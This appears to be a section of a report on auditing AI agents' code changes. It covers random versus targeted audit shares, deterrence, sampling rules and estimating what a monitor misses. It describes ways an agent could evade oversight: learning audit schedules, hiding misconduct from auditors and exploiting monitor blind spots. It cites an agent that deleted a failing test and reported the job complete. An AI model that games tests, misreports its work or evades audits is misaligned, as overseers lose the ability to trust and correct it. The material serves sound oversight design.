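So far the audits have only caught bad actions. They can also prevent them, if the agent expects to lose by misbehaving. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a bad action that escapes, *L* what it loses if auditors catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. On average the agent gets (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so the bad action doesn't pay when

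*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

This condition is easy to meet for a recognisable action. With 160 targeted audits, *p* is about 66%, so a loss of roughly half the gain is enough. In the blind spot, the 40 random audits leave 9,800 changes unopened, so the loss must be 9,800/40 = 245 times the gain, or 491 times if auditors recognise only half of the bad actions they open. Even if all 200 audits are random, the loss must be 49 times the gain.

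In this simple model, deterrence is also all or nothing. A random share that brings *p* only halfway to the threshold deters no misconduct, so the audits' only benefit is the misconduct they catch.

Game theorists study this situation as an *inspection game*. If the auditor never checks, the agent misbehaves, which gives the auditor a reason to check. But if the auditor always checks, the agent behaves, and checking is a waste of time. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The auditor checks just often enough to leave the agent indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, which is the threshold above, and the agent misbehaves just often enough to make checking worthwhile. A harsher penalty then reduces how often the auditor checks but, surprisingly, not how often the agent misbehaves.

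An auditor who can commit to a split avoids this problem by setting *p* slightly above the threshold and keeping it there. Keeping it there is hard because, after a few months of random audits that find nothing, a manager will want to spend the time on something else. If the agent can foresee this, the threat of random audits won't deter it. The company should therefore write the random share down as a rule and have a program draw the cases.

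The condition has a useful extension for misconduct with unequal stakes. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied an authority that pays out benefits or credit and can audit only some of the claims. (The agents of the title are claimants, not AI systems.) One of their examples is an American benefit programme for which applicants must claim to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. An applicant who falsely makes claim *k* receives pay(*k*), and with probability *p*(*k*) the authority audits the claim and collects pen(*k*). Lying is then worth pay(*k*) − *p*(*k*) × pen(*k*). To make every false claim equally unattractive, the authority should set

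*p*(*k*) = (pay(*k*) − *u*)/pen(*k*),

where *u* is what a lie is still worth after allowing for the audits. Claims that pay less than *u* need no audits, since nobody would lie to get them. Applicants whose honest claim pays more than *u* have no reason to lie.

Suppose that 6,000 of the company's changes this week are to manuals, 3,000 to ordinary code and 1,000 to payment code. Hiding a bad change among them is worth 2, 4 and 8 units to the agent, respectively, and the penalty is 200 units in each case. To bring *u* down to zero, the company must audit 1% of the manual changes, 2% of the ordinary code changes and 4% of the payment code changes. That takes 60 + 60 + 40 = 160 audits, which leaves 40 of the week's 200 for targeting. A uniform draw would have to cover 4% of all changes to deter as much, which would take 400 audits. With 200 audits it would cover only 2%, and the agent could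 still profit from tampering with the payment code.

If the company could run only 100 random audits, the same rule would give 0.4%, 1.4% and 3.4%, and every kind of misconduct would still be worth 1.2 units. Das and colleagues show that uniform auditing is best when the stakes are equal, such as when every false claim above some threshold earns the same payment and risks the same penalty. A company that can't tell which changes offer the agent more to gain should therefore start with equal probabilities.

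Auditing slightly too little can greatly reduce the authority's payoff. In one of their examples, claims pay 1 or 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the authority audits exactly a quarter of the high claims, claimants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. They may all lie, which leaves the authority with a payoff of 0.25. If it audits just over a quarter, they all tell the truth and its payoff is almost 1.875. When the audit budget is fixed and too small, everyone makes the highest claim however the audits are arranged. The authority then does best to spend all its audits on the highest claims and collect what penalties it can.

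Part of this carries over to AI agents, because the company can see whether a change touches payment code before auditing it, just as the authority can see the claim. But Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie, that there are so many claimants that no single one matters, and that claimants respond correctly to the odds. They leave unreliable audits and small numbers of agents as open problems, and an AI company faces both.

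### Announced and unpredictable checks

A budget too small to deter all misconduct may still deter some of it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued on this ground that announcing what will be checked is sometimes better than keeping it secret. His working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), sets out the argument for a city with *G* police officers, each patrolling one of its *Z* miles of road. Speeding is worth *V* per mile to a driver, and the fine is *K*. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine on any mile is *KG*/*Z*, so nobody speeds if this is more than *V*, and everybody speeds everywhere if it is less. If the city announces the positions, drivers slow down only on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that *K* is more than *V*. The city should therefore keep the positions secret when police are plentiful or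 fines are high, and announce them when police are few.

Suppose a bad change is worth one unit to the company's agent and the penalty is 30. Two hundred secret audits give an expected penalty of 0.6, which is less than the gain, so they don't deter the agent. If the company instead announces that it will audit all of the 200 changes a week that touch customer passwords, it deters misconduct in those changes. Lazear also allows for intermediate schemes, in which the police patrol at random within an announced stretch of road. For example, the California Highway Patrol announced a crackdown on drunk driving along 250 miles of Interstate 80 for the Fourth of July weekend of 2004. If the company announced a group of slightly fewer than 6,000 changes and drew its 200 audits at random from that group, the expected penalty would be just above one unit, enough to deter misconduct in the whole group.

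The agent can then do as it pleases in the other 4,000. That may be acceptable if the company can choose a safe 4,000. Even corrections to manuals might not be safe, because an agent can insert a malicious instruction that another agent will follow.

Lazear shows that when there are too few tax auditors to deter anyone, secret audits still bring in more revenue than announced ones, because they catch people who expected to get away with evasion. The company would collect evidence rather than fines. If it announced its checks on the password changes, it would find nothing there and learn nothing about what the agent does elsewhere. A company that wants to know how its agent behaves should keep some unannounced random audits going everywhere, even if they deter nothing.

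Concentrating checks in time can work much like concentrating them in space. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) found that random bursts of intensive policing can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, and that Belgian traffic data supported their theory.

The best evidence on predictability comes from fish markets in Chile. The country bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to send inspectors to markets during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors travel in groups to markets in different neighbourhoods on different days. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 such groups to inspection and, among those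 83, randomly varied how often inspectors came and whether their visits followed a regular schedule. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake.

Unpredictable visits lowered the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points relative to groups without inspections. Predictable visits lowered it by 6.0 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). Both schedules had the same number of visits per week, so the comparison is a direct test of unpredictability. The unpredictable schedule was more expensive to run because inspectors had to be kept on call.

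Where visits were predictable, vendors seem to have learned which market inspectors went to and sold their hake in another. The evidence for this is weaker, because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each group, but it fits the main result. In the researchers' model, as in Lazear's, unpredictable visits are best in the long run when there are enough inspectors, and concentrating on one market is best when there are few.

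Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban, which inspectors tended to allow. Among stalls in inspected groups, nearly 70% of those still selling hake were doing one or the other by the end of the month, and practically all were after a fourth visit. This resembles Gans and Holden's prediction that stronger auditing will leave the remaining violations better hidden.

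Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspection backfired because vendors learned its weaknesses faster. Hake sales fell 7.0 points under frequent visits and 16.2 points under infrequent ones, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. It is not a good reason for a company to audit less.

The Chilean vendors could work out the inspectors' schedule largely because they remembered past visits and talked to each other. An agent that starts each session afresh and never learns what the auditors opened can't work out a schedule this way. But if agents can read the audit log, keep notes between sessions or train on the results of past audits, they could learn that a company always audits on Friday afternoons, just as the vendors learned the inspectors' regular rounds. A software company can hide its schedule with almost no effort, so it should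 do so either way.

### What an AI agent stands to lose

Fish vendors lose money when an auditor catches them, but it is much less clear what an AI agent loses. If it loses nothing, *L* is zero and no *p* below 100% meets the deterrence condition.

The most natural response to a bad code change is to reject it. That takes away the gain but adds no loss, so *L* is zero. In the Transluce study, an agent deleted a failing test and reported the job as complete. If the worst outcome is that someone notices and asks for the test back, the agent risks nothing by trying, however large the random share. Even if the agent lost as much when caught as it stood to gain, auditors would have to catch half of such changes to remove the expected gain.

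The company can penalise the agent by training it on what the auditors find. The trainers can then set the size of the penalty, and the agent needn't know about the audits or consider the odds of being caught, because training favours behaviour that earns more reward on average. At a 0.4% audit rate, however, around 245 bad actions would be rewarded for each one penalised, so the agent would have to learn from a very rare event. The training might also teach the agent to hide its misconduct, as the vendors did with their coolers, because the penalty discourages only misconduct that auditors recognise.

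An agent might also have aims of its own that shutdown or the loss of its permissions would frustrate, so it could have a great deal to lose. But the company can't set this loss, *L*, and would struggle to measure it, and an agent that expected a newer model to replace it next month might not care about either penalty. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A company could test whether its own agent responds to the odds of being audited by telling otherwise identical copies that auditors check 1%, 10% or 50% of their actions and comparing what they do.

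*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) gives a more specific reason for caution. It simulates teams of agents that share a reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses its reward. Randomly chosen agents are audited, and those that stayed silent about unsafe work are fined. The paper was motivated by the attack on Hugging Face, where METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human in the transcripts it reviewed.

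The teams in the experiment had already learned to stay silent, and the researchers tested which audits would teach them to report. They compared several ways of distributing the same audit budget, using 24 simulated networks of agents and tasks with eight training runs on each. When every agent was equally likely to be audited, the teams still completed 99.98% of the unsafe tasks. With a structured allocation, they completed 57.41%.

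In the structured allocation, the auditor first concentrates on one group of agents, with fines large enough that reporting is in their interest whatever the others do. Once they report, the tasks they witness stop and no longer reward other agents for staying silent. The next group then needs less auditing, and the same effect carries through the remaining groups. In the main experiments, this left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents with no audits.

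An even spread fails because agents may not learn to report even when the audits make reporting the best policy. Suppose that every task has four witnesses and that each agent independently stays silent with the same probability *x*. A task is completed only if all four stay silent, so if all the tasks together are worth 1 and the expected fines for complete silence come to 1.5, the team's expected reward is *x*⁴ − 1.5*x*. This is zero if everyone always reports and −0.5 if nobody does, so reporting is better. But the reward is lowest when *x* is about 0.72, and above that it rises with *x*. A team that starts out nearly silent and learns by small steps towards higher reward will therefore move towards complete silence. To prevent this, the expected fines for complete silence would have to be more than 4.

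A larger audit budget can make up for a lack of structure. In a related set of runs with eight times the budget, teams under uniform audits stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while completing the legitimate ones in 41 of 48 runs, compared with 44 under the structured allocation. At the original budget, even the structured allocation was unreliable, fully succeeding in only 22 of 192 runs.

The agents were small neural networks playing a single-move game, and the auditor knew in advance which situations were unsafe, so the percentages should not be applied to language models at work. All the allocations consisted of random audits with different probabilities, so the study compares ways of designing the random share and has little bearing on how large that share should be. But it undermines an assumption behind deterrence theory, from the simple threshold to the rule of Das and colleagues, that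 an agent will end up choosing the behaviour with the highest payoff. Agents that learn by trial and error may keep their current behaviour even under audits that ought to deter them.

For now, the company should choose the random share based on what the audits catch and what they let it measure, as if they had no effect on the agent's behavior. If it later finds that the agent responds to the chance of being audited, it can raise the audit rate where the agent would gain most from misconduct.

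## Drawing the cases and presenting them to auditors

If the company settles on 160 targeted audits and 40 random ones, it still has to decide which list to draw the 40 from, whether every change on that list gets the same chance, and what the auditors see when they open a case. A careless draw makes the estimate of how often the agent misbehaves unreliable, and a bored auditor may approve the only bad change in the random sample.

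### Four ways to spend 200 audits

Consider three changes to ordinary code. One scores 94 and is among the week's top 100, one scores 60 and ranks about 300th, and one scores 3. Their inclusion probabilities depend on the selection rule:

| Selection rule | Score 94 | Score 60 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 160, plus 40 from all 10,000 changes | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Top 160, plus 40 from the other 9,840 | 100% | 0.41% | 0.41% |
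| Separate draws within classes of change | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Probability that rises with the score, with a floor | 100% | 12.5% | 0.42% |

Drawing from all 10,000 changes makes the 40 a fair sample of the whole week. If two of them are bad, the company can estimate, without any adjustment, that 5% of all changes are bad, though with a lot of uncertainty. It can also decide whether to draw each change as it arrives, before it knows the ranking. Drawing from all the changes wastes a little effort, because on average 0.64 of the 40 draws will be changes that the auditors are reading anyway.

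Drawing from the other 9,840 avoids the overlap, but the 40 then represent only the changes outside the top 160. To estimate the weekly total, the company has to scale up the number of bad changes found in the random draw and add the number found in the top 160. This usually gives a better estimate than the 40 alone, because the auditors have checked every change in the top 160 instead of sampling them. It works only if they finish all 160. Avoiding the overlap saves only two-thirds of an audit a week, so a company that often leaves targeted audits unfinished should draw from the full list.

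Both rules need a way to break ties. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor can saturate, giving so many actions the same top score that no cut-off fits the audit budget. If 300 changes all score 100, the company should draw 160 of them at random, rather than take the first 160 in the file, and record an inclusion probability of 53% for each.

The third rule groups the changes by how much harm they could do, without using the monitor's scores. With 1,000 changes to payment code, 3,000 to ordinary code and 6,000 to manuals, the company might spend 100, 75 and 25 audits on them, which gives inclusion probabilities of 10%, 2.5% and 0.4%. Errors in the monitor can't affect these probabilities. But the rule also gives up all the information in the scores, so the change that scored 94 has only a 1 in 40 chance of being audited.

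This would be an odd way to spend the whole budget, but it is a sensible way to spend the 40 random audits. Bodkin and colleagues recommend that some audits be random or stratified across organisational units (drawn separately within each) so that a company can follow trends. A uniform draw can easily miss a small unit. If one team is responsible for 100 of the 10,000 changes, it has about a two-in-three chance of getting no random audit in a given week. Reserving one audit for that team ensures it gets one every week, but leaves one fewer for everyone else.

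Under the fourth rule, the company audits all of the top 100 changes, a random 60 of the next 480, and a random 40 of the remaining 9,420. On the invented curve, the top 580 changes include 85% of the recognisable bad ones, so the chance of catching a single recognisable bad change falls from 66% to about 61%. In return, the chance of an audit no longer drops from 100% to 0.4% at rank 160. Suppose five near-identical bad changes rank between 200 and 250. The fourth rule has a 49% chance of catching at least one of them, compared with about 2% under either of the first two rules. That seems well worth the five-point drop in the chance of catching a single recognisable bad change, particularly for a company that doubts its monitor's ranking just below the cut-off.

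### Adaptive bin sampling in American tax audits

A more elaborate version of the fourth rule comes from tax auditing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unreported. It separately audits returns that look likely to owe more, but doesn't use those audits in the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, who worked with the IRS on *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), wanted a single selection that would recover a lot of tax and also give a sound estimate for the whole population.

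Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works like this:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. The program selects the returns with the highest predictions outright. In the best settings, these took 80% of the budget, or 480 audits out of 600.
3. It passes the remaining predictions through a rising curve. A steep curve exaggerates the differences between returns, and a flat one nearly removes them.
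4. It groups returns with similar values into bins. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are audits left, so no bin can run out.
5. It gives each bin a probability in proportion to the bin's average value, with an optional minimum.
6. For each remaining audit, it picks a bin using these probabilities and then picks a return uniformly from that bin.

If *m* audits remain after the second step, each return has an inclusion probability of *mπ*/*N*, where *π* is the probability of its bin and *N* is the number of returns in that bin. Suppose the company uses this method for its 40 random audits, with bins of 840, 3,000 and 6,000 changes and bin probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The inclusion probabilities are then about 2.4%, 0.4% and 0.13%. Because the company knows these probabilities exactly, it can weight each finding by the number of changes it represents.

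Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's own random audits from 2006 to 2014, which covered between 12,756 and 15,635 returns a year. Inspectors had examined every return, so the researchers could see what any selection would have recovered. In each simulated year, each method selected 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, using up to 500 facts about each return. Results arrived a year late, and every method began with two years of purely random audits. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 subsets of the data.

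The study compared adaptive bin sampling with two simpler methods. *Greedy* selection takes the 600 cases with the highest predictions. *Epsilon-greedy* selection makes each pick at random with a small probability, here 10%, and otherwise takes the remaining case with the highest prediction. Epsilon-greedy can estimate total non-compliance either from the prediction model or from its random audits alone.

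| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring the estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
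| All 600 audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The revenue figures in the first five rows have overlapping confidence intervals, so the random element sacrificed little revenue. Adaptive bin sampling recovered more than three times as much as purely random audits. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but their spread was wide enough that a single estimate could easily be a quarter or a third too high or too low. The version of adaptive bin sampling that favours the estimate had about a third less spread than epsilon-greedy selection with the estimate from random audits, but recovered $0.8 million less. Part of this advantage may come from a wider search, since the researchers tried 480 combinations of settings for adaptive bins and only eight for epsilon-greedy.

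When Henderson and colleagues combined both kinds of error into one figure, epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate did best, at 10.5%, compared with 26.8% for the better version of adaptive bins. They still reject this method for public agencies because nobody can guarantee that its bias will stay small. I think this objection is even stronger for AI agents.

The tax model was trained on two years of fully random samples, so its training data included every common kind of return. A monitor with a blind spot would keep predicting that the actions in it are harmless, and an estimate built on those predictions would have the same error.

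The success of greedy selection may not carry over either. The tax predictions were so noisy that greedy selection audited many ordinary returns by accident. This accidental exploration would certainly not reach a blind spot, and Henderson and colleagues warn that it may not be enough in a larger population.

A company that copies adaptive bin sampling should set the minimum in the fifth step for each action rather than for each bin. With a minimum of 5% per bin, a bin of 6,000 low-scoring changes might get only two of the 40 draws. Each change would then have a 0.03% chance of an audit, about a twelfth of its chance under a uniform draw, and blind-spot actions will mostly be in that bin.

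### Drawing late and recording the odds

The company should record each action before deciding whether to audit it, and keep the record where the agent can't edit it. If the draw comes first, a list of the selected changes exists while the agent is still working. If that list leaks, the agent could behave well on only those changes, and the clean audits would make it look safe. Recording first also stops the agent from altering the evidence once it knows it will be audited. If the company holds selected changes for audit, it should record each proposal before making the draw.

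A draw can give every action the right chance of being audited and still be predictable. If the company audits every 250th change from a random starting point, each change has a 0.4% chance of being audited, but an agent that learns of one audit can work out all the others. The program should make a separate draw for each change, using random numbers that the agent can't read or influence.

According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS has kept the details of its selection methods secret, partly so that no group of taxpayers can be sure of escaping an audit. A floor gives some of the same protection without secrecy, because an agent that knows the entire rule still can't be sure that any particular action will escape an audit.

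For every eligible action, audited or not, the log should record the monitor's score and version, the selection rule used and the inclusion probability. The probability is easy to get wrong if it is worked out later. Suppose the auditors draw eight changes each weekday, which looks like a uniform draw of 40 a week. If the agent makes 4,000 changes on Monday and 1,500 on each of the other days, a Monday change has a 0.2% chance of selection and a Friday change has a 0.53% chance. One bad change found in Monday's sample therefore represents 500 changes, while one found in Friday's represents about 188. An analyst who assumed a uniform draw would count each as 250.

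With some selection methods, nobody can recover each item's probability of being selected, even by rerunning the program. Henderson and colleagues used census data on incomes to estimate these probabilities for a version of *Thompson sampling*, which adds random variation to the predictions and then takes the highest. They repeated the selection 1,000 times for each step, and about 75% of the estimates were zero. A company should choose a rule whose probabilities it can calculate before the draw.

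Auditors will also want to pick some cases themselves. Bodkin and colleagues would give them significant discretion, for example to examine work that is important or new. These cases have no known inclusion probability, so the simplest policy is to act on the findings but leave the cases out of the estimate.

*A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) describes a way to build a representative sample that keeps as many of the already audited cases as it can. The method assumes that recorded facts account for how those cases were chosen. The company may be able to reuse 30 payment changes that auditors read because the payments team had an outage, but not 30 that they chose because something about the code looked odd.

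### Single actions, sessions and linked actions

Drawing single changes works badly when the harm comes from a combination of changes. Suppose two changes create a security hole only together, and each has a 0.4% chance of being audited. The chance that auditors review both is one in 62,500, and even then the two may go to different auditors.

The company could draw whole sessions instead. Suppose the week's changes come from 500 sessions of 20 changes each, and auditing a session takes only five hours because the auditor learns the context once. The 20 hours needed to audit 40 single changes would then cover four sessions. Each session would have a 0.8% chance of being audited. Any two changes in the same session would have the same chance of both being audited, which is 500 times their chance when changes are drawn individually.

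For ordinary misconduct, the chance that session audits include a bad change depends on how the agent spreads those changes across sessions. If 50 bad changes fall in 50 different sessions, the four session audits have a 34% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for audits of 40 single changes. If all 50 fall in only five sessions, the chance for session audits drops to 4%. A company that expects misconduct to be concentrated in a few sessions should therefore hesitate to use all its random audits on sessions.

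Some schemes examine actions one at a time and then judge the whole run. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. Auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs, while their selective method caught 72.8% with 71% fewer audits and half the false-alarm rate. Only the full audit caught ten of the unsafe runs. In five of these, the record gave the number of the item the agent clicked but not the text on the button, so the simple rules couldn't tell what the agent had done. In the other five, the AI auditor read the relevant actions, but its adverse verdicts were too mild or too few for the run to be judged unsafe. Adding context to the record would help with the first problem, but the second needs an auditor who considers the actions together.

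Drawing sessions won't help if the two halves of a security hole come from different sessions or different agents. The company can instead draw single changes and have the auditor read every change linked to each one, such as those that touched the same file or used the same password in the past month. The auditor will see both halves if the draw hits either one, which again has a 0.8% chance. If the extra reading doubles the time per audit, the company can make only half as many draws and the chance falls to 0.4%, which is still a large improvement.

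A group of five linked changes enters the sample if any one of them is drawn. Its inclusion probability is therefore about 2%, and the company should log that figure instead of the 0.4% for a single change. The company also has to define the links before the draw, using recorded facts. If an auditor follows a hunch to some other change, that change counts as a case chosen by judgement.

### Why auditors may miss what a random draw finds

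An auditor who knows how a case was selected also knows roughly how likely it is to be bad. In the week with 100 recognisable bad changes and 50 in the blind spot, about 41% of the top 160 changes are bad, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. An auditor who has read dozens of harmless random cases may be skimming by the time a bad one appears.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The contrast between these two conditions is close to that between the company's targeted and random audits.

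Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-security game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The mammography result is more convincing, because the rare items in the game may also have been harder to see.

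*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. The exact size of the shift is doubtful, since small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

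The effect may be smaller in code audits. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses are hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. An auditor who spends half an hour on a change has more time to reconsider than someone who glances at an image for a few seconds. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention, and attention can easily lapse during half an hour of reading dull code. None of these experiments involved auditing an AI agent, so the company should take the direction of the effect seriously but measure its size itself.

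Telling people to be careful or making them slow down is unlikely to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in one series of experiments, only one of seven remedies improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

### One queue with the source hidden

The company can at least avoid telling auditors which cases are random. It should put all 200 cases in one queue, shuffle them and hide both the score and the reason for selection. In the example week, about a third of the cases in this mixed queue are bad, so auditors have reason to read each one carefully. Suppose that auditors would miss 30% of the bad changes in a separate random queue and 7% in the mixed one, as in the photograph experiment. Over a year of such weeks, the random draws would include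 about 18 bad changes, and auditors would recognise between 16 and 17 of them instead of about 12.

Mixing helps less when the agent rarely misbehaves. If only 10 changes a week are bad and all are recognisable, about 3% of the mixed queue will be bad, so the auditors will still be searching for something rare. The company could add known bad cases to raise that proportion.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with known targets into 250 real ones improved detection without a noticeable rise in false alarms. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

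Becker and colleagues also found a limitation that matters for blind spots. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. A mixed queue contains many examples of the kinds of misconduct the monitor recognises, so it may train auditors to look for those and do little to help them find the kinds it misses. Mixing the cases gives auditors one less reason to skim a random case, but they still need instructions that cover more than what the monitor usually finds.

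Hiding the source also means hiding the monitor's reasons, which can help the auditor. If the monitor noticed that line 412 sends data to an unknown address, an auditor who doesn't know this may spend most of the half hour finding it, or miss it. The company can keep most of the benefit of both hiding the source and sharing the reasons by having the auditor record a verdict first, then see the monitor's score and reasons and revise the verdict if necessary. The log should keep both verdicts. If the second step takes five minutes per case, 200 cases a week will take nearly 17 hours, enough time for about 33 audits. The company could save some of that time by showing the reasons only when the first verdict is "harmless" and the score is high.

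Auditors will still sometimes guess whether a case was flagged or drawn at random. They will infer that a corrected spelling was drawn at random and that a case marked urgent was flagged. The company can't disguise the spelling correction, but it can send a few random cases through the urgent queue so that auditors can no longer tell from the urgent mark that a case was flagged.

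## Estimating how much the monitor misses

Suppose the company audits the week's 160 highest-scoring changes and 24 of them are bad. If the other 9,840 changes contain no bad ones, the monitor caught every bad change. If they contain 2,000, it caught about 1%. The company can't learn which is true from targeted audits, and doing more of them would leave the same uncertainty about the changes that score below the new cutoff.

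Boeschoten and colleagues explain in their note on audit samples that audited cases can be used to estimate a checker's error rates only if, among cases with the same background characteristics, the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the checker's verdict. Targeting audits at flagged actions deliberately breaks this condition, so the estimate also has to use the random audits.

### Weighting each find by what it represents

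Suppose the company also audits a random 40 of the other 9,840 changes, and one is bad. To estimate the total number of bad changes, it divides 1 by the inclusion probability of each bad change it found, and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ 1/*p*ᵢ.

The 24 bad changes in the top 160 were certain to be audited, so each counts as 1. The one in the random sample had an inclusion probability of 40/9,840, so it counts as 246. The estimated total is 24 + 246 = 270 bad changes, so the monitor put only about 9% of them in the top 160.

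This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is right on average. A bad change that has probability *p* of entering the sample counts as 1/*p* when it does, so it adds exactly 1 to the estimate on average. This holds even if the monitor's scores are worthless, but not for any change that had no chance of being audited.

A single week's estimate can still be far off. It would have been 24 if the random audits had found no bad changes, and 516 if they had found two. If there are really 100 bad changes outside the top 160, the random audits will miss all of them in about two weeks out of three, and no week's estimate can equal the correct total of 124.

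The company should therefore report an interval. A manager who hears only that the monitor's detection rate is 9% will think the company knows much more than it does. One bad change in a sample of 40 gives a 95% interval for the residual rate of about 0.06% to 13%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of finding one or more bad changes in the sample would be only 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of finding one or none would be only 2.5%. The interval corresponds to between about 6 and 1,300 bad changes among the 9,840. Counting the 24 in the top 160, the monitor's detection rate could be from 2% to 80%.

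Combining weeks helps, as the next table shows for a company whose targeted audits find 24 bad changes a week throughout.

| Random audits | Bad changes found in them | Estimated bad changes a week outside the top 160 | 95% interval | Monitor's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1 week) | 1 | 246 | 6 to 1,300 | 2% to 80% |
| 520 (13 weeks) | 5 | 95 | 31 to 220 | 10% to 44% |
| 2,080 (52 weeks) | 20 | 95 | 58 to 146 | 14% to 29% |

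The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many bad changes the random audits find. After 20 finds, the upper end of the interval is two and a half times the lower end. If bad changes were ten times rarer, the company would need about ten years of audits to reach the same precision.

### What a run of clean audits shows

If the random audits find nothing, the weighted estimate for the unflagged changes is zero, which is almost certainly too low. The company can still work out how high the residual rate could plausibly be. If the rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random audits are all clean is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that 95% confidence allows, which is close to

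3/*n*.

Medical researchers know this bound as the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05 and applies to 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. For small safety studies, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level.

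Forty clean audits show only that the residual rate is below about 7%, so the monitor could still be missing up to about 710 bad changes a week. A year of clean audits (2,080) lowers the bound to about 0.14%, or 14 bad changes a week. Lowering it to one a week would take about 29,500 clean audits, or 14 years at the company's present pace.

Even the bound of 14 a week assumes that the rate was stable all year. If the company replaced the agent after six months, only the 1,040 audits since then apply to the new one, and the bound doubles to 28 a week. The bound also applies only to the weekly average. Some 700 bad changes could all have occurred in a single week without the audits finding any, because the company audited only 40 of that week's changes outside the top 160.

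It also assumes that the auditors recognised every bad change they opened. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. If the company's auditors recognise only half of the bad changes they open, the bound after a clean year rises from 0.14% to 0.29%.

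### The test lawyers use on discarded documents

American lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They call the files that the search rejects the *null set*, and the share of those files that are relevant the *elusion* rate. This rate is equivalent to the residual rate, and lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the null set.

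In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found it reasonable and proportionate to require a drug company to run this test after a keyword search. The company had objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. The judge also remarked that litigants sometimes prefer not to know what a search missed, because a bad answer may cost them money. Managers of an audit scheme may likewise prefer not to learn from random audits what the monitor missed.

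The plaintiffs had asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) calls this a roundabout way to ask for a random sample of 2,400, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399. A margin of two percentage points is too coarse for rare events. For the company, that is about 200 bad changes a week. But if the auditors find no bad changes in the same sample, the upper bound is much tighter, at 3/2,400 or 0.125%, which is about 12 bad changes a week. The company should therefore calculate the interval from what the auditors find instead of quoting a standard margin.

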